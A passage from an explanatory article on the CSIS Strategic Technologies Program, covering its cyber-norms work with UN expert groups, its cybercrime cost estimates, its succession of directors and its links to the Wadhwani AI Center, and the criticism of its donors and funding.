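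An earlier group had failed to agree in 2005. The second agreed in July 2010 on a short report that recommended further talks on norms, measures to build confidence between states, exchanges of information about national laws, and help for poorer countries. The commission observed in 2011 that the United States had blocked UN discussion of the subject for years before changing course.

The 2013 report mattered more because the experts agreed that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace, and that state sovereignty does too. This gave the United States a basis for arguing that the laws of war cover cyberattacks, and gave Russia and China a basis for controlling networks on their own territory. In 2015 a group of twenty experts added eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime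 or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. Obama later said that more than thirty countries had committed to voluntary norms in the G-20 and other forums.

Older versions of Lewis's biography, including the one that makes the claim about the first national strategy, call him rapporteur for the groups of 2010, 2013 and 2015. His current CSIS biography and *James A. Lewis*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, call him a senior adviser to four groups. A rapporteur normally keeps track of the discussion and drafts the report. An adviser supplies expertise and may suggest wording, which can amount to the same work under a less formal title. In either role Lewis, who no longer worked for the government, would have helped the national experts agree on a text but would not have decided whether to accept it.

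The older biography includes only the "successful" groups, which suggests that the fourth was the group that ended without agreement in 2017, though it could also be the one that reported in 2021. "Adviser" is the safer title because it is a weaker claim and he uses it now.

Lewis's 2017 task force doubted that voluntary norms would restrain hostile governments. It suggested considering binding agreements, as in Cold War arms control, but admitted that they had little support. It thought verifying compliance would be difficult but possible, and that deciding how to respond to a country caught cheating would be harder.

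### Talks with China

Lewis also leads the American side of an unofficial dialogue on cybersecurity with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The talks began in 2009. Such meetings are called Track 2 when the participants are private experts and Track 1.5 when officials join them unofficially. CSIS lists "Track 1.5 Dialogues" among the program's resources, and the talks with CICIR have at times been closer to Track 1.5 than Track 2.

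The Guardian reported in April 2012 that American and Chinese officials had taken part in two exercises arranged by the institutes in 2011. In the first, each side explained how it would respond to a sophisticated computer virus. In the second, each explained what it would do if it knew the other side had launched the attack. Such exercises can reveal where one government might misread the other, and CICIR's ties to the ministry make it more likely that the answers reach officials in Beijing.

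There is little evidence that the talks changed either country's policy. China's best-known concession in these years was the 2015 agreement on commercial spying, and the task force Lewis directed attributed it to indictments and sanctions, not dialogue.

### Counting incidents and their cost

The program's most familiar product is probably its list of significant cyber incidents. The list starts in 2006, and the commission was already citing it in January 2011. Staff compile it from public reports, giving the month and a one- or two-sentence description of each incident. The list includes state actions, espionage, and attacks that cost more than a million dollars.

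The list is a convenient chronology but a poor source of statistics. The million-dollar threshold doesn't help determine which cases of espionage are significant, so the staff must judge. Successful spying may stay secret for years, and a rise in entries could reflect more attacks, more disclosure or more press coverage. As an example of underreporting, the commission said that the intruders who broke into Google, in an attack disclosed in January 2010, also hit more than eighty other large companies, only one of which reported a possible loss.

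The program's estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which McAfee sponsored, have the same gap. In his 2009 speech Obama repeated McAfee's estimate that criminals had stolen up to $1 trillion of intellectual property in a year. Critics attacked the figure as an extrapolation from a small survey. McAfee then turned to CSIS, where Lewis and Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official who had sat on the 2008 commission, tried a different approach.

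| Published | Estimated annual cost worldwide |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | $300 billion to $1 trillion |
| June 2014 | $375 billion to $575 billion |
| February 2018 | about $600 billion |
| December 2020 | $945 billion, plus $145 billion spent on security |

In 2013 Lewis and his colleagues looked for plausible limits on the losses from cybercrime by comparing them with losses that societies already tolerate, such as those from car crashes and shoplifting. They estimated that American losses were no more than about $120 billion. In 2014 they collected national estimates and used them to estimate global losses in three ways. Extrapolating from rich countries alone gave $575 billion, using every country with data gave $375 billion, and working region by region gave $445 billion.

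The national figures were the weak point. Germany's estimated losses were 1.6 percent of its economy and Japan's were 0.02 percent. Japan's problem is unlikely to have been one-eightieth the size of Germany's, so the two countries must have been counting different things, and extrapolation carries such errors into the world total. Stolen designs are especially hard to value, since the owner still has them and the thief may never be able to use them. The growth in the estimates from 2014 to 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how fast cybercrime grew. McAfee's advertised 2020 figure of "more than $1 trillion" also included security spending, much of which goes to McAfee and other security companies.

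The authors acknowledged that the data were poor, which is why the early studies gave ranges, and argued that unreported crime made low figures more suspect than high ones. They could reasonably defend their first study, in 2013, against concerns about McAfee's sponsorship because it cast doubt on the company's own trillion-dollar claim. McAfee still had an interest in large numbers, however, and the estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

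## Who has run the program, and where does it sit within CSIS?

Three people have directed the program. James Lewis led it until January 2025, except for a period that began in February 2017, when Denise Zheng became director and the program took its third name. Matt Pearl, who came from the White House, succeeded Lewis.

| Period | Program's name | Director |
|---|---|---|
| About 2001 to at least March 2013 | Technology and Public Policy Program | James Lewis |
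| By January 2014 to February 2017 | Strategic Technologies Program | James Lewis |
| February to about August 2017 | Technology Policy Program | Denise Zheng |
| By May 2019 to at least November 2019 | Technology Policy Program | James Lewis |
| By the end of 2020 to January 2025 | Strategic Technologies Program | James Lewis |
| Since January 2025 | Strategic Technologies Program | Matt Pearl |

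The second name comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's January biography, *Dr. James Lewis* (2014). CSIS (2017) announced the third name and Zheng's promotion on February 9 but did not explain the name change. Lewis stayed in the program as a senior vice president.

Zheng had been deputy director since 2014. Before that, she worked on Plan X, a cyber warfare project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and on cybersecurity legislation for a Senate committee. She was director for six months at most. On August 9, 2017, Business Roundtable (2017), an association of chief executives, announced that she had joined as a vice president in charge of its technology committee.

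It is less clear who ran the program next. William Carter testified to a House committee in January 2018 as deputy director, so he had not taken Zheng's place (Carter 2018, *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies*). Lewis probably resumed the post soon after she left. He certainly held it by May 14, 2019, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 5G networks as the program's director (Lewis 2019, *Testimony Of James Andrew Lewis*).

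CSIS returned to the older name, "Strategic Technologies Program", between late 2019 and the end of 2020. *Ensuring Data Security Against Lawful and Unlawful Threats in the Digital Age* (Carter, 2019) still used "Technology Policy Program" in November 2019. The author's note in CSIS's 2020 report *Video Conferencing Technology and Risk* lists Lewis as director of the Strategic Technologies Program, and he used the same title before the Senate in July 2021. Listings by other institutions are a poor guide to these changes. In November 2020, UK Parliament (2020) listed Lewis's program under its first name, almost seven years after CSIS had replaced it.

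CSIS's 2023 statement that Lewis had directed the program since 2002 therefore leaves out Zheng. CSIS may have ignored a short interruption, or counted Lewis as the program's leader throughout because he was still senior vice president. But the 2017 release naming Zheng as director is better evidence because CSIS published it at the time.

### A small staff with many affiliates

Two or three people did much of the program's visible work in the late 2010s. Carter was its deputy director from at least January 2018 to November 2019 and testified to Congress on Chinese technology and data security. Caitlin Chin was a later fellow, according to her undated Lawfare author page.

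By mid-2026 CSIS listed four resident staff: Pearl; Lauryn Williams, the deputy director; Taylar Rajic, an associate fellow; and Kuhu Badgi, a coordinator and research assistant who became program manager later in the year. A'ndre Gonawela, who was not on that list, co-wrote three of the program's articles that November and may have joined in between.

The same list had sixteen non-resident affiliates, with titles such as senior adviser, senior associate and adjunct fellow. Affiliates usually have their main job outside CSIS and write or speak for the program occasionally, so counting all twenty people on the list as staff would overstate the program's size fivefold.

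Former staff have gone on to work in industry and policy research. Carter went to Google, where he became global policy lead for responsible AI. Zheng moved from Business Roundtable to the consulting firm Accenture. Both spoke on the opening panel of CSIS's *Launch Conference* for its new AI center, alongside the head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Eugenia Lostri, a former CSIS associate fellow, joined Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

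### Artificial intelligence gets its own center

CSIS's work on AI policy began inside the program, years before the center opened. When Zheng became director, CSIS said the program's subjects would include AI, self-driving vehicles, and the future of online privacy. In March 2018 the program launched a report on what it called machine intelligence. CSIS's *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018), which announced the launch event, cited two reasons for urgency: a DeepMind program's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the first fully autonomous vehicles on public roads.

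*A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, by Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues, called for a coordinated national strategy on research, industrial specialization and the social effects of the technology. CSIS disclosed that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton paid for the project and employed three of the co-authors, including its director of machine intelligence. Even with that disclosure, the firm's machine intelligence business is relevant to how readers weigh the report's call for the government to do more in the field.

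Four years later, in April 2022, CSIS set up a separate AI Governance Project and hired Gregory Allen, who had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to run it (CSIS, 2022). Allen was also a senior fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program, and Lewis, the program's director, welcomed him. CSIS did not say outright that the project belonged to the program, but Allen's two titles make it likely.

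A year later, on April 3, 2023, CSIS opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with Allen as its founding director (CSIS, 2023). Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, had committed $5 million. The break from the program was gradual. *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography from the same month, lists him as director of the center and still a senior fellow in Lewis's program.

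The center, now called the Wadhwani AI Center, studies how governments regulate AI, how armed forces and intelligence agencies use it, and how it affects the balance of power between countries. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* also lists semiconductor export controls among the center's subjects, so a different unit now covers part of the field in which Lewis made his career. The program covers a broader range of subjects: cybersecurity, telecommunications, privacy and surveillance, rules for the digital economy, and technology in conflict.

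The work of the program and the center overlaps in practice. CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at Google and OpenAI, as the center's director that November, with an agenda that included data centers. The program also works on data centers. Both have published on Nvidia, and the center has published on Russian and Iranian drones, a topic readers might expect a defense program to cover.

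### The 2024 department

The center and the program both belong to the Economic Security and Technology Department, which brings together CSIS's research on trade, energy, industry and technology because CSIS believes these have become national security questions. Navin Girishankar has been the department's president since July 2024. He was previously a counselor to the deputy secretary of commerce, and before that he worked at the World Bank and the investment firm Bridgewater.

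India-West's *CSIS Names Navin Girishankar Head Of Economic Security* reported that the department would unify "nearly a dozen" programs. In 2026 CSIS listed seven:

- the Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics
- Chinese Business and Economics
- the Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business
- the Energy Security and Climate Change Program
- Renewing American Innovation
- the Strategic Technologies Program
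- the Wadhwani AI Center

The first figure may have included smaller projects, or CSIS may have moved some programs since. For example, New India Abroad's *Navin Girishankar named president of CSIS Economic Security and Technology Department* listed critical minerals among the new department's subjects, but CSIS now groups its Critical Minerals Security Program with its defense programs. The defense group also includes an Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program, so not all of CSIS's technology research is in the department.

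The department has its own management above the program directors. It hired a senior fundraiser in July 2024 and added a vice president, Jen Berlin, from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in April 2025. According to CSIS's *Navin Girishankar*, the department has more than 50 experts and over 100 affiliates, so the program's four resident staff are a small part of it.

CSIS is also changing leaders. In March 2026, it announced that Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would be its next chief executive.

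### Pearl's program

CSIS (2025) announced Pearl's appointment on January 21, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. Pearl had last been director for emerging technologies at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. There he led work on the National Spectrum Strategy, an international statement of principles for 6G networks, and the Cyber Trust Mark, a label for connected consumer devices that meet security standards. Before that, he managed wireless policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and oversaw some of its largest spectrum auctions. Lewis had also written about spectrum in the program's first years.

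His agenda had three parts. The first was digital governance, which includes cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance. The second was infrastructure such as data centers and telecommunications networks. The third covered newer subjects: space commerce, digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, and quantum computing.

The program has largely followed this plan. Between October 26 and November 20, 2026, it listed ten new items, including an event on the memory chip shortage, a commentary on Nvidia and national security, an article on the physical security of data, and another on a record cryptocurrency theft. Pearl and Badgi also wrote about the FCC's Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that the agency considers a security risk.

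Three of the ten were about antitrust, a subject missing from the 2025 announcement. Pearl's view is plain from the title of his commentary, *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*. None of the ten was a full-length report. A single month is a small sample, but it suggests the program spends much of its time responding to the news.

Its largest recent project, the Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation, is closer to the work of the Lewis years. The commission is studying how the United States could build a military service for cyberspace. "Force generation" means recruiting, training and equipping troops. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services now do this for their own cyber personnel, and Cyber Command directs them in operations. A cyber force would train its own people, as the Air Force trains pilots.

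Supporters of an independent cyber force argue that the existing services neglect cyber careers, while opponents expect a costly reorganization that would disrupt current operations. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the commission would examine "the development of an independent cyber force". CSIS describes the task as finding out how the country "can best build" one. That wording implies that the country needs a cyber force, which is the main question in the debate, so the commission's work will be more useful as a plan for one than as evidence of the need.

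### What Lewis does now

Lewis is now a non-resident senior adviser at CSIS, attached to the department rather than his old program. He no longer holds the Pritzker Chair. CSIS appointed Thomas Christensen, a China scholar at Columbia University, to the chair effective June 1, 2025, according to the China and the World Program's *CSIS Names Thomas J. Christensen as Pritzker Chair* (2025). Christensen holds it in the Geopolitics and Foreign Policy Department.

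Lewis has kept writing on cybersecurity for CSIS. In September 2025 he and Julia Brock published a report on how allies could act together on attribution, which means identifying who carried out a cyberattack. Most of what he has published in 2026 is about South Korea. CSIS and NSR, a South Korean institute, studied how the United States and South Korea cooperate on cybersecurity and how they could respond to attacks together.

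Lewis still works with his successors. In January 2026 he recorded a podcast with Pearl on quantum technology. On March 12, CSIS published his report *Active Cyber Defense in the Korean Context*. Active cyber defense generally means disrupting attackers, sometimes on their own networks, as well as protecting one's own networks. An event on North Korean cybercrime followed that month, and a joint report, *Building a Robust U.S.-ROK Cyber Alliance*, came out in May. In June, Lewis discussed the project on a podcast with Williams, the program's deputy director.

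Lewis is also a distinguished fellow in the Tech Policy Program at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank concerned with relations between the United States and Europe. CEPA (2026) announced the appointment on May 1, 2026. Lewis named rethinking the American relationship with Europe and stopping China's "aggressive restructuring of global affairs" as his priorities there. CEPA credits him with drafting the first comprehensive national cybersecurity strategy and co-drafting the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the evidence from his years at Commerce and CSIS does not fully support either claim.

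### Who pays for the work

CSIS publishes lists of its donors every year and discloses support for specific projects in the related publications and events. The lists for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 include gifts of $5,000 or more, grouped by size. They cover CSIS as a whole, so a reader can't work out the program's budget from them.

Several of CSIS's largest donors have a stake in what the program studies. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Amazon, the wireless chip company Qualcomm, and the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX and General Dynamics in the top band, $250,000 and up. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Amazon runs data centers, and the Federal Trade Commission sued it on antitrust grounds in 2023. Amazon's gift doesn't show that it influenced Pearl's commentary on antitrust, but readers of the commentary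 should know about it.

The top band also includes the governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea, as well as Taiwan and the Korea Foundation. The Korea Foundation is relevant to Lewis's recent work, though its gifts could also support CSIS's Korea Chair. Other large donors include the Wadhwani Foundation and the Pritzker family's foundation.

Funding disclosures in individual publications are more useful. CSIS identified Booz Allen as the supporter of the 2018 AI report and McAfee as the sponsor of the cybercrime estimates. Lewis's 2020 report on video conferencing had no direct sponsor and relied on "general support to CSIS". It found that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Cisco's WebEx were no riskier than other online services, and suggested that competitors had encouraged some of the alarming press coverage. The funding note rules out a company paying for that report, but companies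 discussed in it could still have given money to CSIS.

Outside critics have focused on CSIS's military and foreign funding. The Intercept (2021) reported that CSIS was a subcontractor on a $769 million Pentagon contract with Alion Science, a defense company. CSIS's share was only part of that total. The Intercept objected that think tanks that argue for larger military budgets were being paid through a contract meant to improve the government's ability to fight wars. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, the watchdog group that found the contract, thought the arrangement blurred the line between think tanks and contractors. CEPA, where Lewis is now a fellow, was another subcontractor.

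The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, calculated that CSIS received $4.1 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023. Only the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security received more. The institute's *Taiwan funding of think tanks* also criticized CSIS for taking over half a million dollars from Taiwan's representative office in Washington without mentioning this when its scholars discuss Taiwan in the media.

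CSIS's published position is general and does not address these critics by name. *Financial Information* commits CSIS to "full transparency" and points to its donor list and project disclosures. On Taiwan, both CSIS and its critics are partly right. CSIS names the donor, and in a notice from about early 2020 it credited the representative office with funding an event. But someone who reads a CSIS scholar's comment in a newspaper sees neither the notice nor the list. None of these criticisms singles out the Strategic Technologies Program, though its research on China, chips and military cyber forces concerns the same donors.
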